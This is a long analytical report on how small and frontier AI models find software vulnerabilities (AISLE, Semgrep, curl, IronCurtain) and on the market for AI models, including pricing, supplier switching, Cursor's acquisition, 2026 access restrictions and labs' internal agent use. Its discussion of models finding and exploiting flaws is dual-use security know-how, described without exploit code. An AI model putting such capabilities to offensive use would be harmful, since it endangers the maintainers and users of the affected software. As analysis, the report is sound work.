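The best-known test comes from the security firm AISLE, whose founder, Stanislav Fort, described it in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort gave eight small or open-weight models the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, with a short explanation of where its input comes from, and asked them to look for security problems. Each model gave a single answer without tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

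The OpenBSD flaw depends on subtler arithmetic, and only one of the eight models explained it fully. Fort also used a short Java program that looks unsafe but isn't. Several small open models got this right, while most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models got it wrong. (Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and Anthropic's newest models at the time of the April post passed it.)

After Fort published the results, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in the corrected FreeBSD code. Fort then ran the models three times on each version of the code.

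| Model | Harmless Java program | FreeBSD flaw | Corrected FreeBSD code | OpenBSD flaw (Fort's grade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | wrong | found | right 3 of 3 times | A+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | right | found | right 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | right | found | right 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | right | found | right 0 of 3 | B− |
| Qwen3 32B | right 3 of 4 times | found | right 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | wrong | found | right 1 of 3 | D |

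No model comes first on everything, and Fort concludes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". AISLE sells such a system, and has since been bought by Cohere, a model developer, which completed the purchase in November (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*). The changing order is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each column covers a single piece of code, so a different choice of flaws could have produced a different order, and because Mythos isn't in the comparison.

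The perfect score on the FreeBSD flaw means little. These six models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code, so a report from one of them multiplies the odds that the flaw is real by only 1.5. The corrected function looks almost the same as the flawed one, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. But real flaws are rare, and even at a much lower rate, false alarms would far outnumber them. Fort takes this as proof that the surrounding system is essential, but it is also a reason to want a better model.

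### Putting the search back

The main objection is that Fort had already done the search, since the models saw one function from FreeBSD's core, which has about 35,000 files. Some of Fort's prompts also hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. Fort acknowledges both points and calls the results an upper bound on what these models would do in an unaided scan, but argues that a good harness narrows the search in much the same way. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the study less than the people who cited it as proof that a cheap model could find Mythos's flaws in a large codebase.

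Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested a version of the harder task. Semgrep gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability. It then repeated the test with only the relevant function. The table shows in how many of eight runs the model's main finding was at least partly correct about the flaw.

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function |
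|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs when given the whole file and 65 of 80 when given the function alone. (Semgrep's text and tables give slightly different results for DeepSeek.) The scoring was strict and excluded 18 more whole-file runs in which the model named the right function but put a different problem first. Partly correct answers were also common with the function alone. In just three of the 40 OpenBSD runs, the model identified all three parts of the flaw and concluded that the code was unsafe.

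These results seriously undermine the popular reading of AISLE's test, since even leading public models mostly failed once they had to search a single file. They are weaker evidence about whether the task needs Mythos, because Semgrep didn't test Mythos, and Anthropic's harness gives the model much more help than a plain request by letting it form a guess, run the program and try again. Semgrep also has a commercial interest, since it sells code scanners and recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious places before a model examines them.

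### AISLE's scanner for whole codebases

AISLE answered the objection with a simple harness called nano-analyzer, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. For every file, a cheap model first writes a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. A second request prompts a search for flaws, and each finding then goes through several rounds of sceptical review aimed at rejecting it. The model can search the rest of the code but never runs it.

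Three models appear in both of Fort's tests of the FreeBSD flaw. When asked a single question about the isolated function, they found the flaw in 9 of 9 runs and wrongly reported it in the corrected code in 4 of 9. When the scanner gave them the whole 1,653-line file, they found it in 6 of 9 runs and raised a false alarm about it in 1 of 9. A report from the scanner multiplied the odds of a real flaw by 6, compared with 2.25 for a report from the single question, even though the models had far more code to read. Nine runs are too few for these ratios to be precise, and the scanner's false-alarm count leaves out false alarms about anything else in the file.

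GPT-5.4 attempted the same file in both experiments, succeeding in 2 of 8 runs with Semgrep's plain request and in 3 of 3 with AISLE's scanner. Part of that difference may come from scoring, since the scanner can report several findings without ranking the right one first. Fort also wrote the scanner's prompts after the flaw had become famous and tuned them for that general class of mistake.

Fort then ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, over the whole FreeBSD core, which took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them, and AISLE reported another, apparently 26 years old, to FreeBSD's security team. Model calls cost less than $100 in total for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the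 tests.

This shows that a small model in a simple harness can find new bugs in heavily used code without anyone pointing it to the right function, but not how many bugs it misses. Fort doesn't give the share of the reviewed findings that were real, and nobody seems to have checked the hundreds further down the list. AISLE's earlier work on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is a better guide. Of 15 OpenSSL flaws that the company's full system had found, the simple scanner reliably detected only a handful, and none of the models found some of them. On the one OpenSSL flaw that Fort reports in detail, a harder find, the larger GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4-nano in only one, even though both used the same harness.

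### The flaws in curl

The longest public record of competing systems looking for security flaws in the same code comes from curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. Its maintainers, rather than the companies behind the systems, decide which reports count as vulnerabilities.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, which was of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was clearly better than earlier AI tools. However, those tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, so most of the easy bugs were gone before Mythos scanned it.

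| Period in 2026 | Confirmed flaws from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models | Confirmed flaws from AISLE |
|---|---|---|
| June release (18 flaws) | 1 each | 6 |
| September release (10 flaws) | none in the late-August scans | 6 |
| October release (22 flaws) | at least 1 | at least 6 |
| November scan by Anthropic | 5 | – |

The June figures come from AISLE (2026), which also reports that the next-best AI security company found three. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes the September result. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had no further findings. AISLE then sent 29 reports, and six became official vulnerabilities within days, all low severity. curl's own record credits AISLE with at least six of the October flaws. That brings AISLE's total to at least 18 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed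 in 2026 by November.

AISLE's system has been at least as useful to curl as anything the leading labs have offered. But its record on curl isn't a test of small models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that the system combines proprietary models with open ones that AISLE has tuned on its own security expertise. Nobody has published how much AISLE or the labs spent on curl.

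The order of the scans also matters. In another AISLE post, *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek observes that different systems' findings in the same code barely overlap. If so, whichever system goes second will usually find something new. AISLE went second in August, after the labs' systems had stopped finding flaws. Anthropic's new scanning service followed in November and found five flaws that AISLE hadn't reported. A fair comparison would start both systems on the same version of the code with the same budget.

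### IronCurtain

Niels Provos, a security researcher, had a personal reason to look into the OpenBSD flaw because he added the faulty code in 1998. He describes IronCurtain, an open-source harness, on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. One agent directs the investigation by reading a running journal, and sends specialised agents to study the code and build tests. The agents must form a theory by reading the code and confirm it by running the code.

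On the OpenBSD code, the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but did not prove it. Provos then proved it with Opus 4.6 and some manual steering. This is a weak replication, because Provos knew which code to examine. Better evidence came later, when an improved version of the harness found previously unreported vulnerabilities and significant bugs in four widely used projects.

In one of these, Provos replaced Anthropic's models with the open-weight GLM 5.1 and left the harness unchanged. GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library and built a test that confirmed it. But Provos used Opus 4.7, with human guidance, to work out how serious the flaw was. Outsiders can't yet check most of this because Provos is withholding the projects' names until their developers have fixed the flaws.

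The open-weight GLM 5.1 cost about as much to use as Anthropic's Sonnet. Its price per token is lower, but it needed 27 million tokens on average for an investigation. Anthropic's models used about 10 million, which cost $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. A smaller Qwen model could not run the harness. Provos thinks that model quality "sets the floor" for what a harness can achieve, and that commodity models are now good enough. However, GLM 5.1 is a large model, and Provos ran it on Z.ai's servers.

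Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reaches a similar conclusion using GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. This result supports the view that finding these flaws didn't require Mythos, but both models come from frontier labs.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them (turning a known flaw into a working attack). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead.

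The gap is large on tasks with many dependent steps. On CyScenarioBench, where a model must complete a simulated operation from start to finish, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 17% and Gemini 3 Pro in none. AISLE's evidence on such tasks is much thinner. Fort asked small models to reason about exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. They gave sensible assessments, but none came up with Mythos's solution to the hardest part, and Fort didn't test the alternatives they proposed.

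Epoch AI found it harder to judge how much the ability to find flaws had improved. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws disclosed was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work, so much of the rise could come from more searching. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Those improvements are useful when people have to review every report, and AISLE's small models did worst in these areas.

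A system with weaker models can therefore recognise common kinds of flaw, search a large codebase cheaply and, with a capable open-weight model, confirm some of what it finds. Stronger models are still better with subtle flaws, as the OpenSSL results suggest, and their advantage is greatest in long attacks. A company that only wants to secure its own software may rarely need to carry out such attacks. Open-weight models have also been matching the leading labs' cybersecurity results within months, so the tasks that require a stronger model keep changing.

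### Why security suits systems

Running the program can confirm a suspected flaw with little effort, as in MDASH's prove stage, even if a weak model suggested it. A scanner can also examine thousands of files separately, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the others. Missing a flaw does the searcher little harm, so a scanner that finds one flaw in ten is still useful, unlike an assistant that processes only one invoice in ten correctly.

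Even in security, though, running the code can confirm a flaw without showing how much it matters. In November, Anthropic's service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports with material for reproducing them. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Most of the problems were real, but somebody still had to decide whether they mattered. That takes time, and curl's maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to get a rest from them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) counts proving, prioritising and fixing flaws as separate costs from finding them.

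Without a cheap automatic test, the cost of human review makes a better model more valuable. Suppose a system flags 40 risky clauses in a company's contracts, and only 10 are real problems. If a lawyer needs an hour to judge each clause, at $300 an hour, the review costs $12,000. A better model that flags only 20 clauses, including the same 10 problems, would save $6,000, which could easily exceed the difference in price between the models. If an automatic test could judge each clause for 10 cents, the better model would save only $2.

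The security results should therefore carry over best to work with a reliable and inexpensive test, such as mathematics with a proof checker. They may also carry over to repetitive office work where a company has records of past decisions, as with Unilever's trade claims. General programming also has good tests, but elaborate harnesses added little there in the controlled comparisons. In legal advice or business strategy, a mistake may not show up for months, so having a weak model propose a thousand answers mainly adds to what someone has to read.

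## Market data: prices, switching and companies that build on others' models

If cheap models could do most work as well as expensive ones, customers should be switching to them. In December 2025, open-weight models cost roughly 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Their share had reached 45% in August, then fell as xAI's closed model Grok Code Fast 1 became popular.

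*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) takes these figures from OpenRouter's public records and adds usage data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and programming makes up nearly half of its traffic. Azure's customers are probably more established, but the Azure data end in June 2025 and mostly cover OpenAI's models. Neither source covers what the labs sell directly. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

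### Prices

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, or 32-fold a year. Other estimates of the fall are much smaller. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, puts it at around 90% over the first 16 months, or about sixfold a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or a little under threefold a year. The estimates cover different years and define the product differently. Demirer and colleagues use the cheapest model whose score falls in a given band, so one cheap model tuned to the benchmarks can lower their price.

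During 2025, the average price customers paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million tokens for text sent to a model and between $2 and $4 for text the model wrote. Customers bought better models instead of spending less per token. The median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on one index in January and 0.44 at the end of the year, compared with just over 0.7 for the best model by December.

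Labs rarely cut the price of an existing model. Weighted by use, about 1% of closed-model prices changed in a typical week, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models, where several companies often compete to host the same model. A new closed model usually launches at the same price as its predecessor, as Claude 4 Sonnet did.

Few customers used the very best models, though. In December 2025, nine tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less. Programmers chose the most capable models on average (0.51) and translators the least capable (0.32). This fits Nadella's claim that many tasks don't need a frontier model, at least for OpenRouter's customers.

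### Market shares

The leading supplier on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic had half of all traffic early in the year, Google passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took a large share from late August. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60% of traffic, and none had existed in February.

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Du reports that the score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about two equal firms to about five. Concentration is higher within a single kind of work. On OpenRouter, programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored nearly 8,000, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two firms.

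Among larger companies, OpenAI is still ahead, but Anthropic has been catching up. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 executives for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now?* relays a Wall Street Journal report on a survey of about 500 people by Enterprise Technology Research (ETR). *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (Knowles, 2026) reports usage records from thousands of customers of the monitoring company Datadog.

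| Data | Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | 78% | 44% | Models in production |
| ETR, via SaaStr | March 2026 | 56% | 48% | Using now and planning to continue |
| Datadog, via Knowles | April 2026 | 63% | – | Models in production |

In ETR's surveys, Anthropic's figure rose from 21% to 48% in a year, while OpenAI's fell only six points from its peak in September 2025. Most of Anthropic's new customers therefore seem to have added Claude without dropping OpenAI.

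These shares don't show which model is most capable. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sold well because it was fast and cheap, although it was well short of the frontier at release. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's customers had one of its two newest models in production, but only 46% of OpenAI's had GPT-5.2. Many of the rest had adopted an older OpenAI model early and found it still worked well enough. Market data can show who earns money and how easily customers leave, but a supplier can lead the market for years because of habit, price or distribution.

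### How many suppliers companies use

The reported rise in the share of enterprises running three or more model families, from 68% to 81%, comes from the Andreessen Horowitz survey. The survey counted models "in testing or production", so the figure includes a company that relies on OpenAI and is only trying out two others. An outside firm surveyed a non-random sample of senior executives at companies that had at least $500 million in revenue and were already deploying AI. Even if both years' surveys had used random samples of 100, the margin of error on the change would be about 12 points, nearly as large as the 13-point rise.

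Usage records confirm that many companies use more than one model or platform, though they don't confirm the exact figure. Datadog found that 69% of companies ran three or more models, but it counted individual models, so a company using three versions of GPT would qualify. Okta, which manages employees' logins, found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. The share using only one had fallen by 1.2 percentage points since May.

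On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their traffic to a single model. Demirer and colleagues read this as experimentation. Firms may also keep a second model in light use so that they have a tested replacement if their main supplier raises its price. These data predate the spread of harnesses that assign parts of a job to different models, so traffic may now be divided differently.

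### Customers change models more readily than suppliers

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. On Azure, many firms left older models as soon as GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, but they were probably moving from one OpenAI model to another. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* concludes that demand for a new model rarely comes from customers of other developers.

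Suppliers' shares can still swing widely because the market is growing fast. If total use doubles and all the new use goes to a rival, a supplier with half the market drops to a quarter without losing any customers. Similarly, Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share within a week of its launch, while use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend. Low prices helped, as did at least one popular coding app that offered the model free.

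A lab that falls slightly behind therefore probably loses new work first. It is harder to tell whether it later loses its existing customers, because Demirer and colleagues compared only the 20 days before and after each release on OpenRouter. They would have missed a company that took three months to test and adopt a rival's model.

### Why revenue is high when customers can leave

Benjamin Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, extrapolating from recent months. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar puts revenue across the whole AI market at $175 billion a year in June, calculated the same way. That total includes the labs' payments to cloud companies for training capacity, so the two labs' share of what other customers spend is probably well over half.

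The labs can earn this much because a small improvement in quality is worth a lot to some customers. Suppose a closed model costs $2 for a programming task and an open-weight one costs 20 cents. For a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour, the closed model pays for itself if it saves just over a minute of corrections. A company translating product descriptions that nobody checks gains nothing from the extra quality, so it takes the cheap model. In the Toulouse economists' model, cheap open-weight models likewise attract the low-value users, while high-value users stay with premium ones and the premium supplier cuts prices mainly for those in between.

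This explains why the labs as a group earn more than open-weight developers, but not why the labs don't undercut each other. If OpenAI offered an equally good model for $1.50, the programmer could switch to it. Part of the reason may be that buyers respond weakly to price, at least in the short run. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model and found that a 10% lower price brought only about 11% more traffic. Under Bertrand competition, the cheapest host would get nearly all the traffic. Differences in speed and reliability explain some of the weak response, and a small host may not have enough chips to serve everyone who wants to switch.

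Besides changing a line of code, a customer that switches models has to test whether its prompts, tools and checks still work with the new one. Wang and colleagues report that this takes increasing effort.

Information about margins is limited. Anthropic's gross margin is at least 65% on the readings Nicolas cites, and Goldstein and Salib's figures for OpenAI in 2025 imply about 62%. If the two labs together kept 65%, $100 billion in annual revenue would leave $65 billion for training, research and all other expenses. As in Sutton's theory, the labs have to spend much of that on the next model to keep customers who could leave. Wang and colleagues write that "R&D is customer acquisition." Easy switching may therefore raise the labs' costs more than it lowers their revenue.

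### Cursor: from other companies' models to its own

Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, began as a harness for other companies' models. According to Ehsan (2026), *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, programmers liked it partly because it seemed neutral about which model they used. Anysphere then developed its own models, called Composer.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made the March 2026 version. Cursor started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released two months earlier, and continued pretraining it on mostly code. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, in the same harness that customers use.

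This allowed Cursor to train the model to do part of the harness's job. When the record of earlier work gets too long, Composer 2 writes its own summary and continues. Training rewarded the summaries along with the final result, so the model learned what to keep. In Cursor's experiments, this method led to fewer errors than prompting a model to summarise, and used far fewer tokens. An outsider with an open-weight model can therefore get an advantage that Gundlach and colleagues expected the labs to have over outsiders.

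In the table, each model's own developer reported the scores in brackets. The others come from Cursor's harness, except Opus 4.6's first Terminal-Bench score, which comes from Claude Code.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
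| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

The extra training closed about nine tenths of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 on CursorBench, the company's private test. It closed a little under half of the gap on Terminal-Bench, using the higher score for each model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than a point above the figure Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5.

CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. The requests are short and vague, and the median number of changed lines of code is 181, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. These tasks may well be closer to customers' work, but they also resemble the tasks Composer trained on and use the same harness, so Composer should look better on CursorBench than on other tests.

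Composer 2.5 followed on May 18, using the same base model and 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. Handy AI's *Model Drop* lists its score on SWE-bench Multilingual as 79.8%, between GPT-5.5's 77.8% and Claude Opus 4.7's 80.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it scored 69.3%, level with Opus 4.7 but 13 points behind GPT-5.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third behind those two models on several independent coding tests and beat them only on CursorBench, with every model on its default settings.

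Composer 2.5's main attraction is its price. Cursor charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, the same as for Composer 2. A faster version costs six times as much and is no more capable, so Cursor evidently expects some customers to pay a lot for speed alone. Cursor also made Composer 2.5 the default in its model menu. At launch, customers could use the model only inside Cursor (Digital Applied, 2026). In July, the company introduced a plan for India that runs on its own models instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's and costs about $7 a month, a third of the usual Pro price (Popa, 2026).

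By then, Cursor was becoming part of a model developer. In April, it had announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes the Grok models. In June, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, its first model built with Cursor, in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). The purchase closed on August 14. On November 30, SpaceX renamed the Cursor product Grok Build but kept its harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

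Cursor's history partly supports the argument that system-level engineering can erode the leading labs' advantage. With a popular harness, plenty of programming data and a free base model, Cursor came close to those labs on its customers' main task, and a buyer valued it at $60 billion. The price was in shares of a company that had gone public days earlier, so it is weak evidence about Cursor's profits. But Cursor's Composer model isn't purely system-level engineering, because Cursor spent heavily on training. The Decoder reports that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute budget went to Cursor's own additional training.

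The company also decided that this wasn't enough and announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. In its statement on the sale, Cursor (2026) said that access to SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. The deal also creates a risk for customers. Ehsan points out that the product still depends on a rival allowing access to that rival's models, and the rival now competes with Cursor's owner.

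### The labs' own applications

Labs have moved the other way, from models into finished products. ETR attributes much of Claude's growth among large companies to coding assistants. Anthropic sells its own coding assistant, Claude Code, which competes with its customers' products. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft 365 Copilot still led among office chat assistants, but OpenAI's ChatGPT had closed much of the gap.

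So far, the systems that companies build for themselves have most clearly lost ground. Wang and colleagues found that, across most kinds of work, customers were moving from software they had built on a model themselves to applications from outside suppliers. Companies had expected to spend an average of $3.9 million on AI applications but spent nearly $6 million. The survey doesn't show how many customers left an independent application for a lab's, and it excluded coding start-ups, which seem most likely to lose customers this way.

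Better models have also strengthened some independent products. Cursor started by completing the next few lines of code and now carries out whole coding tasks, a change the company credits largely to improvements in models. The same improvements help any lab that sells a competing product.

Platform companies have a strong position with large customers. In the survey, 65% preferred to buy from an existing supplier if it had a suitable product, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with their other software. GitHub Copilot was still the most widely used coding tool among them. But there is evidence that this loyalty has limits. In an earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey, developers' willingness to recommend Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they tried Cursor. Large companies have also become more willing to bypass the cloud providers. About 80% were comfortable using models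 hosted by the labs themselves, up from about 40% in March 2024.

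## Case reports: access to the best models and their use inside the labs

A company that rents a closed model depends on the lab to keep supplying it, and a government can order the lab to stop. If it loses access, the company keeps its harness, data and customers, but it can only combine the models that its suppliers let it call. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government restricted access to the newest models four times.

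### Four restrictions in 2026

In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Microsoft was one of them, but the version of MDASH that outscored Mythos Preview in May ran on models that anyone could rent. Phil Venables, a former security chief of Google Cloud, told Axios that a firm without Mythos would find plenty of vulnerabilities if it ran GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on its own code.

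The government imposed the next restriction on June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, 2026). Later that month, Axios reported, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to organisations that officials had approved, while talks about Fable 5 continued. Both models returned on July 1.

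During those 19 days the administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, citing national security, and OpenAI complied.

The fourth restriction was Anthropic's own decision. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Models already on sale remain available, so customers miss only the next improvement.

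| When | Restricted models | Who decided | What most companies could still rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models |
| June 12 to July 1 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | GPT-5.5 Pro, older Claude models |
| June | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| November | Anthropic's next frontier models | Anthropic | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |

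### How far several suppliers protected system builders

A company that could switch from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 Pro on June 12 lost very little general capability. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.8 ECI points behind, or about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The loss was probably larger in security work, where Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was four or five months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5.

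Builders who didn't use the newest models were less exposed. The version of MDASH that Microsoft announced in July sent its hardest cases to GPT-5.4, which none of these restrictions covered. AISLE, which mixes proprietary and open-weight models, could probably have kept working after losing any one supplier. But a company that needed a month to test a replacement for Fable 5 would have regained access to Fable 5 before the testing was done, so waiting may have been sensible.

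Using several American labs gives less protection when one government can restrict them all. Suppose a company has three suppliers, and each supplier's best model has a 10% chance of being unavailable in a given month. If the causes are independent, the company loses all three models at once in 0.1% of months. But if half of each supplier's risk comes from a government decision that affects all of them, it loses all three in about 5% of months. Something fairly close to this happened in June, when the newest models from two labs were restricted at the same time, though the previous generation stayed available.

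Running open-weight models on its own machines is a company's only real protection against a shared restriction. These models were a poor substitute in June, when the best of them was 11 ECI points behind Fable 5, but Kimi K3 more than halved that gap in July. A company that needs the best model for its hardest cases would still notice the difference.

Even large companies with their own models pay to use models from the leading labs. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

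### Using a model before anyone else

A lab has its newest model to itself between the end of training and the release. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, wrote in September that before its general release, GPT-6 Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage." He said productivity had risen so much that the team brought some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's impression, posted while the company was promoting the model, and it concerns products rather than research. Still, companies rarely say that they gained more from withholding a product than from other things they did that year.

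Early access also helps labs improve the chips and code that run their models. Liberty reports that OpenAI's models helped design its Jalapeño chip, and that code written by Codex with Astra ran selected parts of a model 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code written by human experts. Such speedups apply to every later training run and customer request.

Liberty asks whether such a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to rivals. For example, suppose two labs are level, and one has a new model to itself for three months. If the model doubles the speed of its research, that lab does six months' worth of work while its rival does three, gaining a three-month lead. Once both have the model, they progress at the same rate. If this happens with every generation, the lead grows by three months each time.

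But suppose the rival also removes half of the accumulated lead in each generation, by copying methods and hiring researchers. The lead is then 1.5 months after the first generation and 2.25 after the second, and it never exceeds 3. If the rival removes only a tenth, the lead keeps growing towards 27 months.

In September, OpenAI released Astra and almost immediately announced that an unreleased model, "significantly more capable" than Astra, had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Competitors had only just gained access to Astra when OpenAI already had a stronger model. As Liberty points out, the timing doesn't show that Astra helped to build its successor.

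Labs also restrict their own use of new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company confined Astra to more secure research environments on August 7 because of evidence of possibly critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers were doing more of their work on weaker models.

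Anthropic has gone further with an experiment in which, Amodei says, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In the example above, losing two weeks out of three months would reduce the gain per generation by about a sixth. A pause on general release has the opposite effect because it lengthens the time that only the lab has the model. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model until January, which postpones both the private advantage and the public release.

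### How much research AI agents do

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents in AI research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the November results on how many delegated tasks agents completed without help.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

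Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, rather than from better models. Success rates also vary a lot with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Use of agents has grown even faster than their success. At customer prices, the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. By then, agents were running for an average of 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A rival could rent as many agents, but they could only run on models that are on sale, and the rival would pay the lab's profit margin on top of the running cost.

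This does not mean that research goes 5.7 times faster. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly and the researcher still did the other half, the work would go twice as fast, however many agents were running. OpenAI expects the main bottlenecks to become computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate. In its September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

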